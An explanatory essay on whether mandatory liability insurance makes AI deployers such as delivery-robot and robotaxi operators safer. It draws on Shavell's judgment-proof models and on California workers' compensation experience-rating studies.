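# Does compulsory insurance make deployers of AI systems safer, or only compensate the people they injure?

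## What an insurance mandate is and how it could make anyone safer

An insurance mandate is a law that forbids an activity unless the person or firm doing it carries a minimum amount of insurance. Nearly every US state has one for car owners, and workers' compensation laws require most employers to provide for staff hurt on the job. The main purpose of a mandate is to ensure that victims get paid. Many supporters also expect mandates to prevent injuries. They reason that a company that pays for accidents will want fewer of them. Legal scholars and economists have long debated whether mandates do prevent injuries, and in the past few years they have extended the debate to artificial intelligence.

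Arizona already applies a mandate to one kind of deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or services. The Arizona Legislature's one-sentence *28-1228. Insurance* requires a business that operates a "personal delivery device", such as a robot that brings food across a campus, to hold at least $100,000 of general liability cover for damage the device causes. The same sentence was in the state code in 2022 (Justia, *§ 28-1228*). A parking attendant alleges that in autumn 2023 a Starship Technologies robot knocked her to the ground while she was working in a garage at Arizona State University, and she has sued the company (KYMA, *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries*, 2026). She says the robot backed into her without warning and left her with "severe and permanent injuries" (Weiss, *Delivery robot disaster*, 2026).

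If she wins, and if Starship obeyed the law, insurance will cover at least the first $100,000. Anything more would have to come from extra cover or the company's own assets. Arizona's mandate therefore partly settles who pays, but it does nothing directly to make a fall like hers less likely. It does not require insurers to inspect robots or to charge careful operators less than careless ones. Any gain in safety depends on what insurers decide to do once the law has sent them customers.

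A robotaxi crash in San Francisco shows that compensating a victim and preventing further injuries can happen separately. On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car hit her, then dragged her about 20 feet, because its software mistook the impact for a side-on collision and tried to pull over out of traffic. California revoked Cruise's licence. Cruise suspended driverless operations across the country and recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update that keeps them still after such a crash (Krisher, 2023, *GM's Cruise self-driving unit is recalling all its cars to update software*). It also settled with the pedestrian, reportedly for between $8 million and $12 million (Mathews, 2024, *GM-owned Cruise reached a more than $8M settlement with pedestrian*). The size of the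 settlement may well have made General Motors take safety more seriously, but the software update followed a regulator's intervention and did not require an insurer.

### The terms of a policy

Liability insurance pays what the policyholder legally owes to others it has harmed. If a court orders a robot operator to pay a pedestrian's hospital bills, the operator's liability insurer pays them. The premium is the price of the cover, and insurers have begun to quote it by the day for robots and by the mile for robotaxis (PYMNTS, *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile*, 2026). The limit is the most the insurer will pay. Arizona, for instance, requires car insurance with limits of at least $25,000 for one person's injury or death, $50,000 for two or more people in the same accident and $15,000 for property, according to the Arizona law firm JSH (2025).

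A deductible is the first part of each loss, which the policyholder pays itself: with a $10,000 deductible, a firm that owes $60,000 pays $10,000 and its insurer pays the rest. An exclusion is a clause that removes a kind of loss from the cover. An Arizona car owner and insurer can agree in writing, for example, that the policy will not apply when a particular named person is driving. (Exclusions for damage done by AI are spreading through ordinary business policies.)

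Insurers can tailor premiums to the policyholder in two ways. A risk-based premium depends on what the insurer can observe before any loss, so an operator whose robots stay off fast roads might pay less from the first day. Experience rating raises or lowers the premium according to the policyholder's past claims. The Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating* explains that in many workers' compensation systems, an employer pays more if its injury claims cost more than its industry's average. Insurers can't yet apply experience rating to an AI system that a firm switched on last month, because the firm has no claims history for it.

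A no-fault scheme pays injured people whether or not anyone was to blame, usually in exchange for limits on lawsuits. Workers' compensation is the standard example. Fishback writes that after most states adopted it between 1911 and 1920, an injured worker no longer had to show that the employer had been negligent. Loss control covers the inspections, advice and conditions an insurer uses to try to prevent losses, such as a clause requiring that a human can stop every robot remotely. It has to overcome moral hazard, the fall in care that follows when someone else pays for the harm. For example, an operator might put off replacing worn sensors because its insurer pays for the collisions.

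### Four ways insurance could reduce injuries

The optimistic view has a well-known statement in Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, who argued that in some areas private insurers collect and handle safety information better than government does, and could create better incentives with it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gathers cases of insurers succeeding and failing at this and tries to say what separates them. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the paper.)

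Insurance can improve safety most directly through the price of premiums. Suppose rear-facing sensors cost a robot operator $20,000 a year and prevent injuries worth $50,000 a year on average. If the insurer charges the same premium with or without them, the operator saves $20,000 by leaving them off. If the insurer cuts the premium by $50,000 for robots that have them, the operator comes out $30,000 ahead by fitting them. This works only if the insurer can see the precaution and estimate its value reasonably well. For AI developers, *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) suggests basing premiums on training compute, safety evaluations and the scope of deployment, with a surcharge where the risk is hard to judge. Weil expects competition to keep these prices accurate, since an insurer that charges too little loses money on claims and one that charges too much loses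 the client. That is plausible for losses that occur every year, but less so for losses that take a decade to appear. Trout also notes that critics have found insurers underpricing risk to win market share.

Insurers can also inspect a firm and make cover conditional on what they find. Weil points out that an insurer has a reason to keep monitoring the firm because its money stays at risk for as long as the policy runs, and that it can demand that the firm fix a fault or lose its cover. Fire insurers set a precedent when they backed the bureau, founded in 1894, that became Underwriters Laboratories, because they needed honest tests of electrical equipment. But inspections can become mere paperwork. Trout's list of failures includes insurers who encouraged policyholders to dodge liability through box-checking exercises or by hiding information.

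Refusal is blunter, and it is where a mandate makes the most obvious difference. A firm that no insurer will cover can normally operate uninsured, but under a mandate it has to stop. Weil welcomes this, arguing that the system is working if a developer must slow down because it cannot afford the premium for what it is doing. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) treats the same power as a problem, arguing that many American businesses are in effect prohibited from activities they cannot insure. Both can be right, because insurers refuse for different reasons. One may turn down an operator because its robots are dangerous, another because it has no data and does not want to guess at the risk. Either refusal prevents whatever injuries the activity would have caused, but only the first gives anyone a reason to build a safer robot.

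The remaining mechanism is to ensure that injured people can collect damages. Some firms are judgment-proof, meaning that they have too few assets to pay the damages a court may order, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to restrain them. A mandate makes an insurer's capital available to pay those damages. This alone has a limited effect on safety because, as Trout notes, the firm has no more of its own assets at stake than before. The firm now pays for expected accidents in advance through its premium, but this encourages care only to the extent that the premium depends on how careful the firm is. With a flat premium, the insurer's capital compensates victims but does little to deter carelessness.

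### How insurance could cause more injuries

Insurance can also make policyholders less careful, an effect called moral hazard, whether or not the insurer does anything to regulate their behavior. Trout takes the size of this effect to depend mainly on the policy's limit, because policyholders have less to fear when the insurer absorbs more of the loss. Raising the compulsory minimum therefore compensates victims better but may weaken the incentive to avoid injuring people. Arizona's $100,000 minimum probably weakens that incentive very little for a rich company, because a serious injury would cost far more and the company would pay the rest unless it had bought more cover. A small operator with few assets would have little to lose even without insurance.

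Liability insurance is especially likely to weaken the incentive to take care. People who insure their own homes or bodies still want to avoid a fire or a broken leg, however generous the policy, but a firm that injures somebody else doesn't suffer the injury itself. This difference may limit what the history of car insurance can teach us about AI, because careless drivers usually put themselves at risk too, while nobody rides inside a delivery robot.

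Baker and Swedloff (2013), in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, describe a variety of tools that liability insurers use against moral hazard. These include deductibles, which leave the policyholder with some of the loss, as well as pricing, inspection and refusal to insure. So much of what looks like insurers making the world safer is an attempt to undo a danger that insurance itself creates. By Trout's test, therefore, insurance improves safety only if the insurer's efforts outweigh the moral hazard, compared with a world in which the same firm faces the same liability without insurance.

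### Whose system and whose injury

A developer is an organisation that trains an AI model, and it may also deploy the model. Starship builds the robots it runs, so it is both developer and deployer. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model is only a deployer. Arizona's law applies to the deployer. The Arizona Legislature's *28-1223. Operator* allows only a business to run a delivery robot, requires that a human agent be capable of monitoring or controlling it, and treats the business as the operator when judging whether the robot broke a traffic law. Weil and Trout write mostly about mandates on frontier developers, so their arguments only partly apply to deployers.

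A mandate on deployers can make the AI model itself safer only indirectly, if enough customers with high premiums start asking for safer products. On 26 October 2026, for example, a delivery robot operated by Starship for the company Bolt entered a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. A city bus braked hard and hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. The transport company said up to nine people were injured, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*. Starship blamed the misreading on night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the signals, and sent its robots by other routes while it investigated. Any deployer can change a robot's route, but teaching it to read the signal is the developer's job. A deployer who bought the robot from another company could only complain or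 buy a different one.

The bus passengers had not ordered anything from the robot. Like the parking attendant in Arizona, they were not customers, so they could not take their business elsewhere. When a product hurts its buyers and they can tell, sales fall, and the maker has a reason to improve it with or without insurance. Trout concludes that insurers therefore have less room to improve safety when the victims are customers and more when they are outsiders, most of all in large accidents. AI deployers can harm both groups. For example, a chatbot might give a subscriber bad advice or publish a falsehood about someone who has never used it.

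### What would count as evidence

Researchers use insurers' claims records because they are excellent, but a claim is a request for money, and the number of claims can change while the number of injuries stays the same. Suppose 100 workers a year are injured at a group of firms and 60 of them file claims. The firms' premiums then start to depend on those claims, managers press workers not to file, and the next year only 45 do. Claims have fallen by a quarter, but just as many people are injured. Discouraging or hiding claims in this way is called claim suppression, and researchers at the Institute for Work & Health found that under-claiming of work injuries was common in British Columbia. A mandate may also increase claims without any increase in accidents, because it gives injured people someone to sue who can pay.

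Payouts are a similarly misleading measure of safety. According to Fishback's figures, the cost of American workers' compensation programmes rose from 1.1 percent of covered payroll in 1972 to 2.4 percent in 1990. Yet recorded injuries and illnesses per 100 private-sector workers fell by 32 percent from 1972 to about the end of the century, though the number of cases involving lost workdays stayed roughly constant. Costs rose as benefits became more generous, medical care became more expensive and the list of covered conditions grew. The best measures of safety are those that nobody has a financial reason to distort, such as deaths, or hospital records that don't mention insurance.

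Even if injuries really do fall after a mandate, the mandate may not be the cause, because workplaces and roads grow safer for many reasons and AI systems change from month to month. A useful study compares firms or states that came under a mandate with similar ones that did not, over the same years. Comparing firms that chose to buy insurance with firms that chose not to is weaker, because cautious managers may be more likely to buy it. Mandates also tend to come with other requirements. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the state's current rules for driverless cars, requires a manufacturer to prove that it can pay damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds, and to submit a safety case with supporting evidence in the same application. If the cars then drive well, their record alone cannot show how much each requirement contributed. Effects are also harder to measure when crashes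 are rare. Cruise estimated that without its update a crash like the one in San Francisco might recur every 10 million to 100 million miles, so an operator covering five million miles a year would wait roughly two to 20 years to see one.

The effect of an insurance mandate is hardest to separate from the effect of the liability rule behind it. A liability insurer pays only what its policyholder legally owes, so a firm that owes nothing has little to insure. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, told a group advising California on AI policy that insurance without liability will probably not make companies bear the costs of the harm they do. When a legislature changes the liability rule and the insurance requirement together, a study of the result measures their combined effect. Workers' compensation, for example, made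 employers responsible for injuries that were nobody's fault and also made them arrange cover for those injuries. If deaths at work then fell, the new responsibility might have caused the drop, while the insurance did nothing or even a little harm. To attribute the drop to insurance, a researcher needs a place where only the duty to insure changed and the liability rule stayed the same.

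## What economic theory predicts

An economist can use a model to hold the liability rule fixed and change only the duty to insure, which is not possible in most legislation. Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School did this in a series of papers that later writers still build on. In the earliest, *On Liability and Insurance* (1982), he asked how voluntary insurance affects the incentives that liability creates. He concluded that insurance changes those incentives, but that society is still better off if people can buy it.

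Shavell, in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000), later explained the reasoning with numbers. Suppose a $1,000 safety device cuts the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10 to 7 percent. If the insurer can see whether a customer has the device, it takes $3,000 off the premium of those who do, so customers buy it. If the insurer cannot see this, a customer with full cover has no reason to buy the device and pays a premium of $10,000. A $60,000 policy, by contrast, leaves the customer with $40,000 to lose, so the device saves the customer $1,200 on average and is worth buying. The insurer can foresee this and charge 7 percent of $60,000, or $4,200. Many customers would prefer the smaller policy at that price, so the market limits moral hazard on its own, but a law requiring full cover would prohibit that policy.

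If anything, that is an argument against a mandate, but it assumes that injurers can always pay for the harm they do. Franzoni (2026), in *Efficient liability law with costly insurance*, points out that the 1982 model also assumes competitive insurers with no running costs, whereas administration takes 30 to 40 percent of the premium in most insurance markets. Running costs make insurance more expensive without changing the logic much, but the logic changes completely when injurers cannot pay.

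### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the standard model of such injurers. Let x be what a firm spends on care each year and p(x) the probability of an accident that year, which falls as x rises, though each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. H is the harm an accident does and A is the firm's assets. The cost to society is the cost of care plus the expected harm:

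x + p(x)H

The efficient level of care is the x that makes this sum smallest. At that point one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm. An uninsured firm does a different sum. Under strict liability it owes damages for any harm it causes, careless or not, but it cannot lose more than it owns. It therefore minimises

x + p(x)min(A, H)

where min(A, H) means whichever of the two is smaller. A firm with assets greater than the harm takes efficient care. A firm with less takes too little, and the poorer it is, the less care it takes.

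Suppose a small trucking firm runs driverless vehicles. It has $10 million in assets and a 4 percent chance each year of causing a $50 million accident. A backup braking system would halve that chance and cost $500,000 a year. Expected harm would fall from $2 million a year to $1 million, so the brakes are worth twice what they cost. But the firm can lose only its $10 million. Its own expected loss would fall by just $200,000 a year, from $400,000 to $200,000, so it will not buy the brakes.

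The firm also won't buy insurance. Full cover would cost at least $2 million a year, and four-fifths of that would pay for damages the firm could never have paid anyway. Shavell found that a firm in this position never buys cover if it cares only about its average outcome, and that a more cautious firm buys it only if its assets exceed some critical level. So the firms whose victims most need the money have the least reason to insure, which is the main economic argument for compulsory insurance. Trout cites studies of environmental liability as strong evidence that firms with few assets behave this way. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), and Weil's work both apply the idea to AI developers, but it fits small deployers at least as well.

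One complication for the model is that victims can no longer collect money a firm has spent on care, which lowers the effective cost of precautions for a firm near bankruptcy. Trout credits this point to the economist T. Randolph Beard. For the trucking firm, the reduction is 2 percent of $500,000, or $10,000 a year, which is far too little to change its decision. Shavell noted that the effect matters less the rarer the accident.

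The choice of liability rule matters more. Under a negligence rule, a firm owes nothing if it took the care courts expect. If courts expected backup brakes, fitting them would remove all of the firm's liability instead of half. Any firm with more than $12.5 million would then fit them, compared with $25 million under strict liability. The trucking firm, with $10 million, would skip them under either rule. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper on the same model, finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care requires money instead of effort, but with the numbers used here, negligence still produces more.

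### What compulsory cover does to the firm's choices

Suppose the law requires the trucking firm to carry $50 million of cover, and insurers charge a fair premium, equal to what they expect to pay out. The table shows how much the firm saves each year by halving its risk. It also shows whether the firm would buy the $500,000 brakes and, in a separate case, whether it would buy a $100,000 precaution that works just as well.

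| Arrangement | Yearly saving from halving the risk | Buys the $500,000 precaution? | Buys the $100,000 precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $200,000 | No | Yes |
| Full cover, premium tracks care | $1 million | Yes | Yes |
| Full cover, flat premium | Nothing | No | No |
| Flat premium, $5 million deductible | $100,000 | No | Breaks even |

If the premium depends on the firm's level of care, the firm pays a premium of $2 million without the brakes and $1 million with them. Spending $500,000 on the brakes therefore saves it $1 million in premiums. The same reasoning applies to any precaution, because the premium equals the expected harm, p(x)H. The firm then minimises x + p(x)H, the sum of its spending on precautions and the expected harm, which is also the socially optimal goal.

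If the insurer cannot see what precautions a firm takes, it has to charge careful and careless firms the same premium. The trucking firm pays $2 million whether or not it takes precautions, so it drops even the $100,000 precaution, which it would have bought if uninsured. Its yearly accident risk rises back from 2 to 4 percent. In this case the mandate ensures that victims can collect in full, but it also doubles the expected number of victims.

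Shavell's example was an electric utility with $200 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could do $1 billion of harm. If the law makes the utility carry a $1 billion policy, it may skip extra inspections and staff training that would not affect its premium. Without insurance, it might pay for them because all its assets would be at stake. Shavell expected insurers to find it easier to verify equipment than behaviour. This is a problem for AI systems because much of their safety in use depends on behaviour. An insurer can confirm that a truck has backup brakes, but will struggle to know whether the remote supervisor is watching the screen.

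Checking whether a deployer takes care also costs money. The brakes produce a net gain of $500,000 a year, so nobody gains if checking that they are fitted and working costs more than that. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, which favours a mandate for AI developers, accepts that the cost of monitoring is one reason insurers' tools reduce moral hazard without eliminating it.

Few mandates require enough cover for the worst possible accident. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) therefore models a law that sets a total, z, which a firm's assets and cover must reach together. When insurers observe care, the firm minimises x + p(x)z, its spending on care plus its expected liability. The trucking firm then buys the brakes only if z is more than $25 million. If the law set z at $15 million, victims of a major crash would receive another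 $5 million, but the firm still wouldn't buy the brakes.

When insurers cannot observe care, any amount of cover reduces it, but a small policy may reduce it very little. If the trucking firm has a $20 million policy, a $50 million accident still bankrupts it. The only change is that the firm has less to lose, because it has spent up to $800,000 of its assets on the premium. The $100,000 precaution is still worth at least $184,000 to the firm, so the firm still buys it. Care against the $50 million accident falls sharply only when the cover is large enough for the firm to survive one, at a little over $40 million. Care against ordinary crashes would fall sooner, since a $20 million policy would pay for most of them in full. Raising the compulsory minimum therefore makes firms more careful if insurers can judge care and less careful if they cannot.

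A deductible restores part of the incentive. If the trucking firm has to pay the first $5 million of any loss, halving the risk saves it 2 percent of $5 million, or $100,000 a year. That is half of what it stood to save without insurance and a tenth of what society stands to gain. The firm would only break even on the $100,000 precaution and would still ignore the brakes. A bigger deductible would help, but the firm cannot pay more than it owns, and the premium comes out of the same assets. With a flat premium, no deductible can fully restore the care the firm took when it was uninsured.

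### Fewer trucks or safer trucks

Even a flat premium can prevent injuries by discouraging the activity. Without insurance, the trucking firm expects accidents to cost it $400,000 a year, so it will run its trucks as long as they earn more than that. With compulsory cover, it pays $2 million a year. If the trucks earn $1.2 million, the firm closes. It should close, because even with the brakes fitted, precautions and expected harm would total $1.5 million a year. A premium that rises with mileage also gives the firms that stay open a reason to drive less. Shavell thought insurers could usually observe the amount of an activity more easily than the care taken in it.

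A mandate with flat premiums might therefore reduce total injuries while raising injuries per mile. Anyone who measures only the total could mistake a smaller industry for a safer one. The mandate may also close some useful businesses. If administration takes 35 percent of the premium, a careful firm that ought to pay $1 million will pay about $1.5 million, which some useful firms won't be able to afford. Shavell worried more about individuals who could not raise the money for a premium at all, and thought this less of a problem for firms that can borrow against future earnings.

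The 2005 paper also compares compulsory insurance with a simpler rule that requires anyone taking part in an activity to have a minimum level of assets. If insurers can observe how careful firms are, insurance is better because it lets poorer firms take part and makes them careful too. If insurers can't, the asset rule may be better because it keeps out firms with little to lose, and the remaining firms stay careful because they bear their own losses. Trout adds that the better rule may depend on what the firm controls. An asset rule may suit precautions that make accidents less likely, while insurance may suit those that make accidents less severe. California lets makers of driverless cars use either insurance or their own funds to cover claims. By Shavell's reasoning, this choice could greatly affect how careful the manufacturer is, even though it may not matter to a victim.

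Shavell also analysed a ban on liability insurance, like the Soviet Union's, and found that it could make people more careful where insurers cannot observe how much care they take. The same model can therefore support requiring insurance or forbidding it, depending largely on what the insurer knows, so economic theory provides no general presumption in favour of mandates.

### Waiting for accidents instead of watching for carelessness

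An insurer that cannot observe how careful a policyholder is can still use experience rating, which bases premiums on past claims. Each claim is late and imperfect evidence of the policyholder's care. Shavell acknowledged in 2000 that the prospect of a higher premium after a claim gives even a fully insured firm some reason to take care.

The strength of this incentive depends on the size of the premium increase. Suppose that after an accident the insurer adds $1 million a year to the trucking firm's premium for five years. Halving the risk of an accident then saves the firm an expected $100,000 a year (2 percent of $5 million), ignoring interest. This is the same incentive as the $5 million deductible gave, because experience rating is in effect a deductible that the firm pays afterwards, in instalments. To match the $1 million incentive of a premium that tracks care, the increases would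 have to total $50 million. The firm doesn't have that much, so it would close rather than pay them.

Even modest premium increases are a weaker incentive if the firm may close before paying them. If the firm has an even chance of still being in business when the higher premiums fall due, the incentive drops to $50,000. If its owners plan to sell up next year, they can ignore the increase. They might also wind up the company after a crash and start another with a clean record, unless insurers trace owners from one company to the next. Accidents this rare are also weak evidence of how careful a firm is. A careless firm with a 4 percent yearly risk has a 66 percent chance of getting through a decade without one, against 82 percent for a careful firm. Experience rating should work much better for an employer with dozens of minor injuries a year and no plans to close.

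Insurers could also investigate after an accident and refuse to pay if the firm had left out a precaution that the policy required. This is cheaper than inspecting everyone, and Shavell showed that it works about as well as observing care in advance for injurers who can pay their own debts. It works less well on the trucking firm, because an uncovered accident would cost the firm at most its $10 million. The threat of refusal is therefore worth no more than 4 percent of that, or $400,000 a year, which is enough to make the firm buy the $100,000 precaution but not the brakes. Refusal would also leave the victims able to collect only from the firm's own assets, which the mandate was supposed to prevent.

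### The insurer may be unable to pay too

Everything so far assumes that the insurer can pay a $50 million claim. Suppose the trucking firm buys its $50 million policy from an insurer that has only $12 million. In a serious accident the insurer would pay what it has and go bankrupt, so it has no reason to charge for anything beyond $12 million. Its discount for the brakes would be $240,000. The firm would still owe the rest of the damages, but this would add at most $200,000 to its incentive to install the brakes. The total incentive would be at most $440,000, and the brakes cost $500,000, so the firm would not install them even though its policy appears to meet the law.

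Competition could make this worse. The weak insurer can charge $480,000 for a policy that a sound insurer would sell for $2 million. A customer with plenty of assets would be wary, since it would have to pay whatever the insurer couldn't. The trucking firm would lose everything in such an accident anyway, so it has little reason to pay more for an insurer that will be able to compensate its victims.

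Shavell observed that a liability insurer resembles any other party that the law holds responsible for someone else's harm, such as a parent company, and he cited work by James Boyd and Daniel Ingberman suggesting that such parties may hold less capital to limit what they can lose. He did not model insurers doing the same, but if they do, a mandate can only work as well as the rules that make them keep enough capital. Trout would bar AI developers from meeting a mandate through a pure captive, an insurer that the policyholder itself owns. That seems sensible, since a captive with little capital of its own adds almost nothing to what the firm already has at stake. Even well-capitalized insurers have limits. Trout estimates that the commercial market can cover at most about $20 billion, and an insurer that could easily pay for one accident may fail if the same software fault causes fifty.

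### When a mandate should reduce harm

Shavell's models and the objections to them suggest that the more of these conditions hold, the more likely a mandate is to make firms careful. Researchers can check each condition against real mandates.

1. The firms can do more harm than they can pay for, and they did not already carry enough insurance. A mandate should have its largest effect on firms with few assets. If accident rates fall just as much at rich firms that were already insured, the cause is probably something else.
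2. The law makes the firms liable for the harm, and victims can prove who caused it. If only half of the trucking firm's victims could do so, the discount for the brakes would shrink to $500,000 and the firm would gain nothing by fitting them.
3. Insurers can observe the precautions that matter, at a reasonable cost, and they price accordingly. One test is whether two similar firms with different safety practices pay different premiums before either has had an accident.
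4. Where insurers can see only claims, the claims are frequent enough to distinguish careful firms from careless ones, and the firms last long enough to pay the higher premiums.
5. Firms bear a meaningful part of each loss themselves, and can afford to. If premiums are flat and deductibles are small, the theory predicts more injuries per mile or per hour worked than there would be without a mandate.
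6. The compulsory minimum is high enough to make expensive precautions worthwhile, and insurers have the capital to pay claims of that size.
7. The victims are strangers to the firm, or customers who cannot judge the danger. Like Trout, Shavell saw less need for a mandate when the victims are the firm's own customers, and he argued in 2005 that it then tends to do more harm than good.

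## Workplace injuries when premiums follow an employer's claims

Experience rating, which ties an employer's premiums to its past claims, is more likely to work in workers' compensation than in most kinds of insurance. Workplace injuries are common enough across employers to produce useful statistics, employers owe benefits regardless of fault, and insurers must report claims to a central bureau. Workers' compensation also allows an unusually clean comparison, because within one US state only some employers are experience-rated, while all face the same liability rule and the same duty to insure. If the two groups are otherwise alike, any difference in their injuries comes from how insurers set premiums, not from the mandate, which applies to both.

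Much of the evidence comes from California, where the law requires premium differences large enough to encourage safety, as Zhang, Li and colleagues explain in *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (2023). They work for the Workers' Compensation Insurance Rating Bureau of California (WCIRB), whose members are insurers and which runs the state's experience rating.

### From an injury to a premium

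WCIRB gives each employer above a certain size a number called an experience modification, or X-Mod. The X-Mod compares the employer's claims over three years with the average for businesses of the same size in the same industry. An X-Mod of 100 percent is average. An employer with a standard premium of $100,000 pays $75,000 if its X-Mod is 75 percent and $125,000 if it is 125 percent. Every insurer in the state must use the same number, so an employer can't escape a bad record by changing insurers.

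An injury raises an employer's premium only after a delay. The three years of claims used to calculate a premium normally end a full year before the new policy starts, partly because insurers first report a policy's claims 18 months after it begins. An injury in the 2022 policy year therefore does not affect the 2023 premium. It raises the premiums for 2024, 2025 and 2026, and then drops out of the calculation.

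The current formula is:

X-Mod = (actual primary losses + expected excess losses) ÷ expected losses

Expected losses are what an average employer of that size and industry would cost its insurer over the three years. Primary losses are the part of each claim below a cut-off that depends on the employer's size. For the part above the cut-off, WCIRB uses the average instead of the employer's own claim costs.

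Suppose a bakery has a standard premium of $20,000 a year and expected losses of $30,000. The first $6,000 of each claim accounts for $9,000 of those losses, and amounts above $6,000 account for the other $21,000.

| Claims in the three years | X-Mod | Yearly premium | Extra premium over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | $14,000 | – |
| One of $2,000 | 76% | $15,167 | $3,500 |
| One of $10,000 | 90% | $18,000 | $12,000 |
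| One of $200,000 | 90% | $18,000 | $12,000 |
| Two of $10,000 | 110% | $22,000 | $24,000 |

Like the bakery, real employers have faced premium increases larger than the small claims that caused them. Neuhauser, Mendeloff and Seabury (2012), in *Experience Rating Workers’ Compensation Insurance*, calculated that under the rules of the time, a single $3,700 claim could add $12,000 to a small employer's premiums over three years. Such an increase gives employers equally strong incentives to prevent minor injuries and to hide them.

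The incentive is much weaker for the worst injuries. A $200,000 claim costs the bakery only $12,000, the same as a $10,000 claim does. This is a sensible way to predict future costs, since one enormous claim is mostly bad luck and several small ones suggest a dangerous workplace. But it means experience rating encourages an employer to take precautions against a catastrophe mainly when those precautions also prevent cuts and sprains.

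Some of the more detailed rules are meant to correct the incentives. California leaves the first $250 of every claim out of the calculation, which WCIRB says removes any reason to hide small "first aid" claims. In the table, the bakery's $2,000 claim therefore counts as $1,750. Washington State charges an employer the average cost of a death claim whenever a worker is killed. According to the state Department of Labor & Industries' *Experience Rating Questions & Answers*, the actual cost depends on the number and ages of the worker's survivors, which have nothing to do with how dangerous the workplace was. Without the rule, an employer would pay less for the death of a worker who had no family.

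California also leaves Covid-19 claims out of experience rating for accidents dated from December 2019 to the end of August 2024, according to WCIRB's *September 1, 2024 Revisions to the California Workers’ Compensation Experience Rating Plan* (2024). The pandemic struck many employers at once, so an employer's Covid-19 claims were probably a poor measure of how careful it was. An insurer would have the same difficulty if one faulty AI model injured people at hundreds of businesses. Raising all their premiums would penalise careful deployers for the developer's mistake, but if the insurer ignored the claims, they would not affect anyone's premium.

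### Employers who cross the threshold

The smallest employers have no X-Mod. An employer in California qualifies for one only if its expected losses exceed a threshold, which WCIRB raised from $10,200 to $10,400 in September 2024 because of wage inflation and new loss rates. Expected losses depend on payroll and on how dangerous the work is, so a roofer qualifies with fewer staff than an accountant. Two firms of nearly the same size can therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold, and a little growth can make the lower one's past claims start to affect its premium.

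Neuhauser and colleagues used this threshold to estimate how experience rating affects claims. They chose California employers whose standard premiums were within 30 percent of the threshold, then about $8,000 a year, and had changed little in the preceding years. Some became experience-rated for the first time and stayed so for at least three years, while the others remained unrated throughout. The researchers compared how claims changed in the two groups, so that anything affecting all small employers, such as safer machinery, would cancel out.

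Across about 380,000 observations, the newly rated employers' claim costs fell by 8.4, 10.8 or 15.7 percent by the third year, relative to the others, depending on which of three statistical models is used. In the two models that separated the number of claims from their cost, the number fell and the average cost per claim did not change.

These were early results. A year later, the California Commission on Health and Safety and Workers' Compensation (CHSWC), which paid for the research and whose members represent employers and unions, published a smaller range. Its *2013 Annual Report* put the fall in losses at 6 to 9 percent. This lower range is the safer one to rely on. At that rate, a group of small employers with 100 claims a year would have 91 to 94 once their premiums depended on their claims. This is a modest response, given that a minor claim could cost an employer three times its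 own value in premiums.

Neuhauser and colleagues included only employers that reported payroll in all five years of the study, which limits how well their results apply to any mandate aimed at firms with few assets. Firms that closed sooner had less reason to respond, because they would never pay most of the higher premiums. The effect across all small employers, including those about to fail, is probably smaller than among the survivors.

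Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with later data and found a larger difference. In the first year of experience rating, claims per dollar of payroll fell 17 percent more among newly rated employers than among similar unrated ones, and claims involving time off work fell 36 percent more. WCIRB listed the 17 percent figure first among the highlights when it announced the study.

But neither figure was statistically significant. The study compared 5,309 newly rated employers with 2,644 unrated ones, and most had no claims during the four years. Based on the published estimate and its standard error, the true effect on all claims could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 41 percent to a rise of about 17 percent. According to the published coefficients, claims among the newly rated employers hardly changed in that first year. The gap came from an estimated rise of about 20 percent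 among the unrated employers, which could be due to chance.

The two groups were also not very alike. About 56 percent of the newly rated employers had no claims in all four years, compared with 72 percent of the unrated ones. So this part of the WCIRB study adds little to what Neuhauser and colleagues found with far more data. Its result is in the same direction, but it would be wrong to cite 17 percent as the effect of experience rating.

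Because so many employers have no claims, a clean record is also weak evidence that a small firm is safe. If a typical small firm has a 56 percent chance of going four years without a claim, a firm that is twice as dangerous still has a 31 percent chance.

### Employers whose premiums go up

The stronger part of the WCIRB study concerns employers that already had an X-Mod. Zhang and colleagues identified 14,757 whose X-Mod rose from below 100 percent to above it, by an average of 34 percentage points. An increase of that size would have cost an employer with a standard premium of $20,000 about $6,800 more a year. The comparison group was 226,177 employers whose X-Mods had not changed or had changed in some other way.

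In the first year after the increase, claims per dollar of payroll fell 3 percent more among the penalised employers than among the rest. The difference grew to 5 percent in the second year and 8 percent in the third. All three differences were statistically significant, though the first only just, and the uncertainty range for the third-year figure is about 3 to 12 percent. For claims involving time off work, the difference reached 11 percent by the third year. The gradual growth is consistent with employers taking time to make their workplaces safer.

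Any study of this kind has to account for regression to the mean. An employer's premium goes up because it had an unusually bad year, and the year after a bad one is usually better even if nobody does anything. A study could mistake that improvement for an effect of the higher premium. In WCIRB's figures, the penalised employers had 200 claims per $100 million of payroll in the year that pushed up their X-Mods. The next year they had 121, a fall of 40 percent before the higher premiums took effect.

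Zhang and colleagues avoided most of this by measuring from the later year, after claims had already dropped. Claims then fell from 121 to 114 among the penalised employers in the first year of higher premiums, and from 86 to 85 among the others. This method removes the effect of a single unlucky year but may not remove slower changes. For example, if an employer had hired many inexperienced workers, its injuries might keep falling for several years as they learned the job.

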